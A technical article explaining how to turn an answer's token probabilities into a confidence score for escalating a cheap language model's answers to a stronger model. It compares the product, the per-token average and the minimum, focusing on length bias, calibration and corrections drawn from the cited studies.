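# Minimum token probability versus the product as a confidence score for escalating language-model answers

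## From token probabilities to a decision to escalate

In a language model cascade, a cheap model answers every question first, and questions whose answers seem doubtful go to a stronger, more expensive model or to a person. This handoff is called escalation. The cheap model can handle most questions, so a cascade saves money, and it can also improve the answers within a fixed budget. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget.

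The hard part of escalation is spotting doubtful answers before anyone has checked them. The escalation software needs a single confidence score for each answer, but the model gives it a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities together has the strongest theoretical justification. Taking the smallest one is a popular alternative, and the two methods can disagree completely about which answer to escalate.

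### Token probabilities and the chain rule

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to one. The software picks one token, often the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit (*A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, 2025).

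The token probability is the probability the model assigned to the token it generated, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. Commercial interfaces usually return its natural logarithm, the "logprob". OpenAI's *Using logprobs* explains that a logprob of 0.0 corresponds to a probability of 100%, and that lower probabilities have negative logprobs.

An example in the documentation of Together AI, a company that hosts models for others, shows the effect of conditioning each token on the ones before it. The model writes "New" with a logprob of −0.396, a probability of about 0.67. It then writes " York" with a logprob so close to zero that the probability rounds to 1.00, because hardly anything else can follow "New". Any doubt about naming New York therefore shows up only in the first token's probability.

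The same thing happens when the first token is wrong. If a model names the wrong novelist, the surname can follow the first name with near certainty. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) points out that each token probability is calculated as if the text so far were correct, which it may not be. A high token probability therefore means that the token fits the preceding text, and a reader who takes it to mean that the answer is true will sometimes be badly wrong.

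To get from single tokens to the whole answer, one multiplies. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the answer. Then

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It follows from the definition of conditional probability: the chance of two things together is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Apply that again for each further token and the formula appears. (Strictly, the probability that the model writes this string and then stops has one more factor, for the end marker.)

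By the chain rule, the product of the token probabilities equals the probability of the whole answer. This holds for any joint distribution, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) says, "This identity is exact." Some papers are therefore wrong to say that the product assumes tokens are independent. It would assume independence only if each factor ignored the earlier tokens, so that $p(y_2 \mid x)$ replaced $p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) calls models that do this "fully-factorized" and compares them with autoregressive models, which include language models that write token by token.

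In the New York example, the exact probability of the two tokens together is 0.67 × 1.00, or 0.67. If " York" can come second only after "New", its probability before the first token is known is also 0.67, so assuming independence would give 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) states more generally that when one event makes another more likely, assuming independence underestimates their joint probability.

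So the product is the model's true probability for that exact string, but that doesn't establish that it is a good estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two quantities from the start in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. In their mathematical problems, the tokens of a final answer can be highly likely given a chain of reasoning that has already gone wrong.

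### The escalation rule

Let $s$ be the score of the first model's answer and $t$ a threshold. If $s < t$, the system escalates; otherwise, it returns the answer. Later, we discuss how to choose $t$.

The rule is much older than language models and comes from pattern recognition, where a classifier either assigns one label to an input (a letter to a scanned shape, say) or declines to answer. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives an optimum rejection rule and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

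Chow's rule follows from comparing the expected losses of answering and refusing. Let a wrong label have loss 1 and a refusal have loss $c$. If the most probable label has probability $p$, answering has expected loss $1-p$. Refusing therefore has the lower expected loss when $1-p > c$, or equivalently $p < 1-c$, and the two choices are equally good when $p = 1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example $c = 0.2$, which gives a threshold of 0.8. The classifier answers whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold $p$ falls. The rule assumes access to the true class probabilities, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states, whereas a trained network provides estimates of them.

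The rule is easy to apply to a cascade as long as the first model picks one label. Instead of refusing to answer, the system asks the second model, and it uses the probability of the chosen label as the score. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method is very hard to beat for classifiers.

Chow's rule can't be applied directly to written answers, because they don't come with a single probability to compare with $t$. Gupta and colleagues point out that a classifier produces one distribution over labels, while a language model produces one per token, and the number of tokens varies between answers. The literal translation of Chow's rule treats the whole string as the "label" and uses its probability, which is the product of the token probabilities. But there are other ways to summarize these probabilities, and Chow's argument gives no reason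 to prefer one once the string's probability no longer matches the chance that the answer is right. Ma and colleagues split the choice of summary into deciding which tokens to count and deciding how to combine their probabilities.

Practitioners choose between the minimum and the product through a software setting. CVS Health's *White-Box Uncertainty Quantification*, the documentation for a toolkit that scores model answers, lists "sequence_probability", "normalized_probability" and "min_probability" as options for the same setting.

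### What a cascade costs

Every question pays for the first model, and only the escalated ones pay for the second as well. If the first model costs $c_1$ per question, the second costs $c_2$, and the escalation rate (the share of questions that move up) is $r$, the average cost per question is

$$c_1 + r\,c_2,$$

the formula Gupta and colleagues use. Take a second model twenty times as expensive as the first, and escalate a quarter of the questions. The average cost is 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6 units, against 20 for sending everything to the strong model. Where a person does the second job, $c_2$ is mostly the price of that person's time.

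The formula assumes that the score adds no cost. This is nearly true of scores built from token probabilities, which arrive with the answer, but other kinds of score need extra work from the first model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, studied one that draws ten answers to each question and measures how far they disagree in meaning. At an escalation rate of 30%, they calculate that the strong model's cost per answer must be more than 14.3 times the first model's before the cascade saves money. With a single answer per question, which is all that token probabilities need, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.4, and this is a large part of their appeal.

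### Ranking and calibration

People ask two different things of a confidence score, and a score can do well on one and terribly on the other.

One requirement for a confidence score is that right answers score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

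In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the probability of the response token had an AUROC ranging from 0.71 for the small model Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o. The confidence that the same models stated in words or percentages had a much lower AUROC, between 0.51 and 0.70. These were multiple-choice questions, so one token was enough to identify the answer and there was no need to combine probabilities across tokens.

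It can also fail completely. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) examined token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability at each step, in small models on five datasets. Right and wrong answers had the same average entropy, close to zero, and no threshold on it could separate them.

When the escalation threshold is tuned on past answers, only the ranking of the scores matters. Halving every score or taking its logarithm changes the threshold, but the same answers are escalated. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved a version of this in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. They compared three goals: Chow's fixed penalty for refusal, a ceiling on the error rate among accepted answers, and a floor on the share of answers accepted. The best strategy has the same form in all three cases, and building it requires only a score that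 correctly ranks the inputs by expected loss.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) gives an example from a cascade for educational assessment. Both models scored all 2,100 decisions in advance. The researchers then tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and looked for the cheapest one that kept kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's result. This method did not require a confidence of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance of being right.

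The AUROC is also limited, because it measures only how well the score separates the first model's right answers from its wrong ones, and escalation helps when the first model is wrong and the second is right. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, Pishehvar and colleagues found that both of their models lacked the knowledge, so escalating with a perfect detector of the small model's errors would mostly have produced a second wrong answer.

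The score should also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers that score 0.8 should be right. Calibration alone is not enough. If a model is right 70% of the time, giving every answer a score of 0.70 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to escalate.

The reverse case is common. Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on a hard set of arithmetic problems, where it was right 26% of the time. They scored each final answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The average gap between score and actual accuracy was 0.72, so the scores must have been close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike. They then applied isotonic regression, a standard correction that fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, and the gap shrank to 0.03. Such a curve can create ties but never puts a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring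 one, so the correction did almost nothing to change which answers a tuned threshold would escalate.

A score must be calibrated if its value will be used as a probability, for example to set $t$ at 0.8 based on Chow's arithmetic, or to tell a customer that an answer is 90% likely to be correct. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) describes calibration as a well-documented problem for cascades that rely on confidence thresholds. Good token-level calibration does not solve it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) explains that, for scanned documents, the score has to be calibrated for whatever is being decided on, and a well-calibrated token score is not automatically a calibrated probability for the whole document.

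### Three answers, three scores

Three invented answers show how much the choice of score can change which answers are escalated. Answer A has only four tokens. Answer B is long, and its token probabilities are uniformly high. Answer C is fairly long, and its token probabilities are high except for one, which might belong to an uncertain date or just an unusual choice of word.

The product score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. The geometric-mean score raises that product to the power of one over the number of tokens, which gives a kind of average probability per token. The minimum score is the smallest token probability.

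| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.85, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.654 | 0.899 | 0.85 |
| B | 120 tokens at 0.98 | 0.089 | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| C | 59 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.30 | 0.166 | 0.970 | 0.30 |

Because the scores are on different scales, anyone using them would tune a separate threshold for each. A shared threshold of 0.5 would escalate B and C under the product, only C under the minimum, and nothing under the geometric mean. A fairer comparison escalates the same number of answers under each score. If exactly one of the three answers goes to the stronger model, only the order within each column matters. The product then escalates B, the geometric mean escalates A, and the minimum escalates C.

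## Why the product of token probabilities falls with length

Although each of answer B's 120 tokens had a probability of 0.98, its length alone gave it the lowest product of the three invented answers. A token probability is never more than 1, so each additional token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

### Exponential decline

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \ln p(y_1 \mid x) + \ln p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \cdots + \ln p(y_n \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}).$$

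No term is above zero, so the running total can't rise. If the typical token has probability $p$, the total is $n \ln p$ and the product is $p^n$. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, which makes the formula exact even when the token probabilities are very uneven.)

| Tokens | Product at $p = 0.99$ | Product at $p = 0.98$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.817 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.133 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.000041 |

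The values in the two columns are close at 10 tokens but differ by a factor of about 160 at 500 tokens, which is most of a page of prose. At that length, both values are far too small to interpret as the probability that the answer is right.

A fixed threshold $t$ therefore acts as a length limit. The system keeps an answer when $p^n \ge t$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln p$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

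$$n \le \frac{\ln t}{\ln p}.$$

With $t = 0.5$, the length limit is 68 tokens at a typical token probability of 0.99 and 34 tokens at 0.98. The system escalates any longer answer, whatever its content.

Lowering the threshold raises the length limit slowly. Each halving of $t$ adds the same number of tokens, about 69 when $p$ is 0.99. A threshold of 0.01 would allow 458 tokens at that probability, but it would screen out few short answers, because even a four-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.32 would pass.

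Tuning the threshold on past answers doesn't solve this, because length also affects how answers rank. A 10-token answer with a probability of 0.90 for each token has a product of 0.349, while a 120-token answer at 0.99 per token has a product of 0.299. The short answer ranks higher even though the model was ten times as uncertain about each token, so any threshold that escalates the short answer also escalates the long one.

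*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) rejects the joint probability for comparing sequences of different lengths because it falls with length. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, describe this decline as exponential but wrongly attribute it to the "conditional independence of the token probabilities". The product shrinks with each additional factor below 1, whether or not the factors are independent.

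In practice the decline is somewhat slower than exponential, because token probabilities tend to rise over the course of an answer. Gupta and colleagues found that later tokens were more probable on average in translations between French and English. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) also reports that after position 20, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens, which makes a typical token about 16% more probable than one ten places earlier. The rise has to level off, since a log-probability can't exceed zero. The first tokens in that study were also highly probable, because many answers opened with stock phrases.

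### The probability of one wording

The product is the probability of one exact string, but the person asking usually cares about the answer's meaning. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The two correct answers have a combined probability of 0.9, but a system that escalates any answer whose product is below 0.6 would escalate "Paris".

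Write $s$ for a string and $c$ for its meaning. The probability of the meaning is the sum over all strings that express it:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x).$$

If each string has one meaning in the context of the question, the chain rule also gives

$$p(s \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\cdot p(s \mid c, x).$$

The product of token probabilities equals the probability the model gives to the answer's meaning times the probability of this wording given that meaning. For "Paris", these factors are 0.9 and about 0.56. Because the second factor is at most 1, the product is never higher than the probability of the meaning, but it can be far lower. Suppose a model gives one meaning a probability of 1, and its sentence contains ten places where two phrasings are equally likely. Each full wording then has a probability of only $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001.

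Longer answers usually contain more of these choices. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a model asked what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. Its answer repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin before the Moon landing. These details add factors to the product but hardly affect whether the answer is right. An awkward phrasing of a correct answer can also lower the product. However, each additional name or date gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

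Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether the probability of a response's meaning is a good measure of confidence. They drew 50 responses to each question, reduced each to a short answer, and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments with models from four families. Nearly all the base models, which were trained only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether the prompt asked for a word or a full sentence. A full sentence has more tokens and more possible wordings, so the product of its token probabilities would normally be lower, but the model's confidence in the meaning remained a good guide to accuracy.

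The result has limits for deployed systems. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident, and step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics even in base models. Drawing 50 responses to every question would also cancel much of the saving from using a cheap model first. A score computed from a single response reflects only one wording of the answer.

Even a model with perfect probability estimates would assign tiny products to long answers, because any particular long wording is improbable. Gupta and colleagues offer another explanation for length bias, which is that the model's token probabilities are imperfect estimates and their errors compound. If a model underestimates every token probability by 1%, the product after 100 tokens is only 37% of what it should be.

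### The same problem in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation met this problem before language model cascades existed. Translation systems search for a highly probable output, usually with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps a fixed number of the best ones, called the beam size, at each step. In neural systems, a larger beam often made translations worse, although it should have improved them, and the translations also tended to be too short.

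Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, argued that overly short translations and the drop in quality with wider beams had the same cause. A translation can end at any step, and one that ends early has fewer factors in its product. In one example, the correct translation began "The British women won". The empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1 (a probability of about 0.00004), and the correct translation had fallen below that by the third step. A search with a narrow beam would discard the empty translation early, but one with a wide beam could keep it and eventually select it.

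In a Russian–English translation system, 37.3% of the outputs were empty at a beam size of 1,000. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 24.9 at a beam size of 10 to 3.7 at 1,000. Two existing corrections, dividing the log-probability by the length and adding a fixed reward for each word, recovered most of the loss.

Translation systems used the product to choose between candidate translations of the same sentence. Because the product favors short strings, the chosen translations were too short. A cascade uses the product to compare answers to different questions, some of which need long answers. Those answers score lower because of their length, so the cascade sends too many of them to the expensive model.

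### Length and escalation in FLAN-T5

Gupta and colleagues carried out an early systematic study of this effect in cascades. Their first model was FLAN-T5 Base, a small Google model trained to follow instructions, and their second was the larger FLAN-T5 Large. They analyzed length using French-to-English translation from the WMT14 benchmark, with 3,003 test examples. The prompt included two worked examples, and the model chose the most probable token at each step.

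They scored every translation by several methods, converted the scores to ranks to make the methods comparable, and plotted the ranks against the number of output tokens. They also included an oracle that ranked the examples by how much better the second model's translation was than the first's, as measured by BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a human reference. The oracle needs both translations and the reference, so a real cascade can't use it, but it shows how strongly a good ranking would favour escalating long outputs.

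The oracle favoured long outputs for escalation, but only moderately. The translations with the lowest products were notably longer than the rest, so the product escalated long outputs too often. The average log-probability, which gives the same ranking as the geometric-mean score, had the opposite bias, escalating short outputs too often. The rise in token probabilities helps to explain this, because a short translation consists mostly of early tokens, about which the model is less certain. The minimum score also favoured long outputs, since a longer output has more chances to contain an improbable token.

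The main pattern remained when the researchers switched to beam search, so the way the model generated its translations didn't cause it. The product still favoured escalating long outputs much more than the oracle did, and the average still favoured escalating short ones.

### How much of the decline is justified

The oracle's preference for long outputs suggests that length carries some information about quality. Gupta and colleagues found a direct reason for this in the longest translations, which often contained repetitions. One began with the announcement of a new David Bowie album and then kept repeating "a little bit" and "a little". They expected that the larger model could fix outputs like this, so a score should escalate them.

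BLEURT scores were also lower for longer outputs. For FLAN-T5 Base on French–English, the correlation between BLEURT score and output length was −0.20. Across five model sizes and three translation tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to −0.58.

A good confidence score should fall with length when longer answers are worse. Length bias is the part of a score's rise or fall with length that differences in quality don't justify. By this definition, a score unrelated to length can also be biased if quality declines as answers get longer.

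Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how both uncertainty and quality change with length in newer models. They took 2,000 examples from each dataset and fitted straight lines to normalised values. Their uncertainty score was the negative logarithm of the product, so a positive slope means that longer answers looked less certain. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta:

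| Task | Slope of uncertainty | Slope of quality |
|---|---|---|
| French–English translation | 0.519 | −0.043 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.418 | −0.277 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.142 | 0.062 |

Subtracting one slope from the other wouldn't measure the bias exactly, because uncertainty and quality are different quantities, but the tasks clearly differed. In translation, uncertainty rose steeply with length while quality hardly changed, so nearly all of the effect was bias. In mathematics, longer solutions were more often wrong, probably because harder problems need more steps, so much of the product's decline was justified. Longer summaries were slightly better than short ones, but the product indicated less certainty for them.

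Across three models and eight translation datasets, uncertainty always rose with output length, with slopes from 0.20 to 0.63. Vashurin and colleagues also used these fitted lines to correct the scores, a method covered in the next section.

In reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, length alone can be a strong sign of error. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested three of these models on four benchmarks, using only the number of generated tokens as an uncertainty score. This score had an AUROC of 68.6%, close to the 69.6% of the best established method they compared, which required five additional passes through the model.

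Braun and colleagues then divided the outputs into ten groups by length and compared right and wrong answers only within each group. The AUROC of length fell to 52.4%, near guessing, as expected when the compared answers have similar lengths. Any confidence score that does well overall but poorly within the groups has mostly been measuring length. Such a score may still help a cascade on similar questions, but it adds little to a token count.

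The justified part of the decline is hard to measure because the quality metric can have its own length bias. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven automatic ways of marking answers to questions. One common metric, ROUGE-L F1, measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, because five of its six words don't match. Several earlier studies required a score of at least 0.5 to mark an answer correct, so they would have marked this one wrong.

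An error like this makes the product look better than it is, because both the product and the metric penalise long answers. Santilli and colleagues saw this effect when they used answer length alone as an uncertainty score. Length was competitive with established methods when they graded answers by word overlap or a similar metric, but came last when they used another language model as the judge. The language model's judgements also agreed better with human judgements than those metrics did on a sample of 450 answers.

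Some of the BLEURT correlations may also come from the metric, but any reader can see the repetitions, so at least part of the decline in quality is real. That decline may be specific to the model. For French–English, Vashurin and colleagues found almost no decline in quality with length in Llama 3.1 8B.

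## Averaging and other corrections for length

The usual remedy for the product's length bias is to convert it to a per-token average. Averaging removes the heavy penalty on long answers, but it often introduces a milder bias in their favour and can hide a single token with very low probability.

### Two kinds of average

*LUMOS* (2026), which uses the geometric-mean score to measure how strongly a model prefers an answer, writes it in two equivalent forms:

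$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right).$$

In practice, software uses the form on the right, adding up the logprobs, dividing by the number of tokens and exponentiating. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, is one divided by this score, so a geometric mean of 0.8 is a perplexity of 1.25. Escalating the answers with the highest perplexity is therefore the same as escalating those with the lowest geometric mean.

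The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities themselves and divides by $n$. It is never below the geometric mean, and a very improbable token lowers it much less. If nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 0.89 and the geometric mean is 0.50. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, compared the two on short descriptions of code and consistently found the geometric mean better calibrated.

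The score was still badly calibrated. Only 13% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's descriptions of Python code were close enough to a human-written one to count as correct, and the average gap between score and success rate was 0.68. Fitting a logistic curve to past results reduced the gap to 0.01.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) credits Malinin and Gales with popularising this kind of length normalisation in 2020, and calls it a heuristic. Kuhn and colleagues wrote that it had little theoretical justification despite its empirical success. Unlike the product, the geometric mean isn't the probability of any event.

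### Dilution

Suppose one token has probability $q$ and the other $n-1$ have probability $p$. The geometric mean is then

$$p\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{1/n}.$$

As $n$ grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the weak token's influence disappears. With one token at 0.30 and the rest at 0.99:

| Tokens | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.30 |
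| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.30 |

In a 100-token answer, the weak token lowers the geometric mean by about 0.01. Another 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.975 would have a lower geometric mean and would go to the stronger model first, even though none of its tokens is weak.

Averaging can hide a single low-probability token. This is a problem when the token is the year of a treaty and the year is the one detail worth checking, but it is harmless when the model was only choosing between "big" and "large".

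Dilution doesn't affect the product. Replacing a token probability of 0.99 with 0.30 divides the product by 3.3, however long the answer is. But adding about 119 tokens at 0.99 has the same effect, so differences in length can easily outweigh the effect of one low-probability token.

### Why averaging overcorrects

Later tokens are usually easier to predict than early ones, so the average tends to rise with length. This is why Gupta and colleagues found that using the average escalated too many short translations. Suppose the first five tokens of an answer each have a probability of 0.6 and all later tokens have 0.98. Although the opening is equally uncertain whatever the answer's length, the geometric mean is 0.77 if the answer stops after 10 tokens and 0.96 if it runs to 100.

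Virk and colleagues saw the same rise when Code Llama 70B, an open model for programming, described Java code. The median token probability climbed above 0.9 after about 20 tokens and stayed there. Each token narrows what can follow, so by then few important choices remain.

They therefore tried averaging only the first few tokens, choosing the number on separate data. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on Java, the first seven tokens all carried useful information, and including any more made the score worse. Across three models and two ways of prompting, the shortened average gave significantly better confidence scores in five of six Java set-ups but only two of six Python ones, where the descriptions were shorter. Shortening could also make the score worse, because the procedure sometimes kept only four tokens and lost useful information. These models are now old, and a good cut-off for a one-sentence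 code description is unlikely to suit a page of prose.

Names are an extreme case of predictable tokens raising the average. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, examined the token probabilities of "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" as an answer to a request to explain Obama. The probabilities were near zero through "Harry Potter" but near their maximum from "Philosopher" onwards, because the beginning of the title makes the rest predictable. A longer title would have raised the average without making the answer any more correct. On Mintaka, a set of factual questions, they found that the correlation between average probability and correctness tended to weaken as they averaged over more tokens.

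Their own remedy was to avoid long answers by instructing the model to answer in one word, then computing confidence from the probabilities at the first token. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the AUROC on Mintaka from 0.65 to 0.72 but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.69 on ParaRel, another set of factual questions. The method is also unsuitable for a cascade whose users want a paragraph.

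### Forced tokens

It is hard to tell exactly which tokens were real choices in free text, but much easier when the model has to pick from a fixed list of labels. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, arranged the labels in a tree that branches wherever two labels first differ. They call a token a decision token if the tree has an alternative to it at that point; otherwise the token is forced.

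One dataset has the labels "SUPPORTS", "REFUTES" and "NOT ENOUGH INFO". Once the model has written "NOT", the rest of the label is almost certain. Suppose that each word is one token, that "SUPPORTS" and "NOT" each have a probability of 0.5, and that "ENOUGH" and "INFO" each have a probability of 0.99. The product is 0.50 for "SUPPORTS" and 0.49 for "NOT ENOUGH INFO", which is nearly a tie, as it should be. The geometric means are 0.50 and 0.79, so the longer label scores much higher just because it has more words.

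Forced tokens do this because they have probabilities close to 1. They barely change the product, but each of them adds one to the number of tokens and so pulls the average up. Cook and Song's decision-only scoring leaves them out. If $D$ is the set of positions of the decision tokens and $m$ is their number, the averaged version is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in D} \ln p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right).$$

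They tested eleven open models on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. To get a confidence, they divided the chosen label's score by the sum of the scores of all the labels. These are averages over nine of the models, leaving out the two smallest Llama models, with the labels written inside JSON, a structured data format:

| Score | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, all tokens | 0.713 | 0.760 | 0.222 |
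| Product, decision tokens only | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| Geometric mean, all tokens | 0.681 | 0.738 | 0.249 |
| Geometric mean, decision tokens only | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.185 |

The score affects accuracy because it also determines which label is chosen. Averaging over all tokens lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, and leaving out the forced tokens restored it. A few models accounted for most of the drop. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, was right 51% of the time with the ordinary average and 71% with the decision-only average.

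With labels in plain text, accuracy was the same under all four scores. The product had an AUROC of 0.764 with or without the forced tokens, while the geometric mean had 0.759 with them and 0.754 without. Averaging therefore did not help distinguish right labels from wrong ones, although the geometric mean without the forced tokens was better calibrated than the product.

Cook and Song also tried a weaker correction, which Google had designed for machine translation. It divides the log-probability by $((5+n)/6)^{0.6}$ instead of $n$. For a ten-token label, the divisor is 1.7 rather than 10. In plain text, this correction matched the product's AUROC and was slightly better calibrated.

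Decision-only scoring also takes less computation, since the model doesn't have to calculate probabilities for forced tokens. On the three datasets with the most labels, it took 88% to 96% fewer steps. A free-form answer has no list of permitted alternatives, so software can't find its forced tokens this way. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* describes one option, TokenSAR, which replaces the plain average with one that weights each token by how much the text's meaning changes without it.

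### What dividing by length assumes

Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as a claim that the expected uncertainty of an answer doesn't depend on its length. This is sometimes roughly true, but it fails when longer answers are more doubtful, for instance when a benchmark expects a short answer and the model gives a long, rambling one.

Their experiments used open models from the OPT family and a score based on several sampled answers to each question. Normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, where the reference answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all are single words or short phrases. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers. On five sets of short-answer questions about images, its score had a higher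 AUROC with raw probabilities on three and with normalised ones on two, but never by more than 0.01, so the choice hardly matters for short answers.

Averaging doesn't always improve scores for long text. *UMAS* (2026) scores systems in which several language models work together and the amount of text varies a lot. Its score uses total log-probabilities and had an average AUROC of 0.745 over 20 settings. Replacing the totals with per-token averages made it worse. Length alone reached 0.66 in the same settings, but only 0.56 when comparing texts of similar length. When length is informative, dividing by it discards some of that information.

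### Measuring the trend and subtracting it

UNCERTAINTY-LINE, the method of Vashurin and colleagues, replaces this assumption with a measurement. As well as the product, they measured how two averages vary with length: perplexity, for which they use the mean negative log-probability (this gives the same ranking), and mean token entropy, which averages the spread of the model's whole distribution at each step. These are the fitted slopes of uncertainty against length for Llama 3.1 8B, with the product's repeated for comparison:

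| Task | Product | Perplexity | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| French–English translation | 0.519 | −0.079 | −0.102 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 |

Long outputs looked more certain under both averages, although dividing by length should have prevented this. In translation, the averages were far less biased than the product. Perplexity had a negative slope in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but the steepest was only −0.175.

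Averaging worked less well on the other two tasks. In mathematics, confidence measured by perplexity rose with length, although longer solutions were more often wrong. In summarisation, perplexity had a steeper slope against length than the product did, and the small improvement in quality with length justified only part of that slope.

Vashurin and colleagues treat translation quality as independent of length, reasoning that a long translation mostly reflects a long source text. They write that most of the fitted quality trends were not statistically significant, but in their tables 45 of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and quality metric have a p-value below 0.05. The trends were nearly flat, with slopes between −0.18 and 0.17, but calling quality independent of length is too strong.

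Length bias in the metrics may also be part of the problem. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found such bias in a version of the trained quality metric MetricX that scores translations without a human reference. Vashurin and colleagues used a different version of MetricX and two other trained metrics, so this finding calls for caution about the flat trend but does not refute it.

The correction starts with a straight line, fitted to the uncertainty $u(y)$ and length $|y|$ of past outputs:

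$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta.$$

For each new output, the method subtracts the uncertainty that the line predicts for an output of that length. The residual is the corrected score:

$$u^{\text{corr}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y).$$

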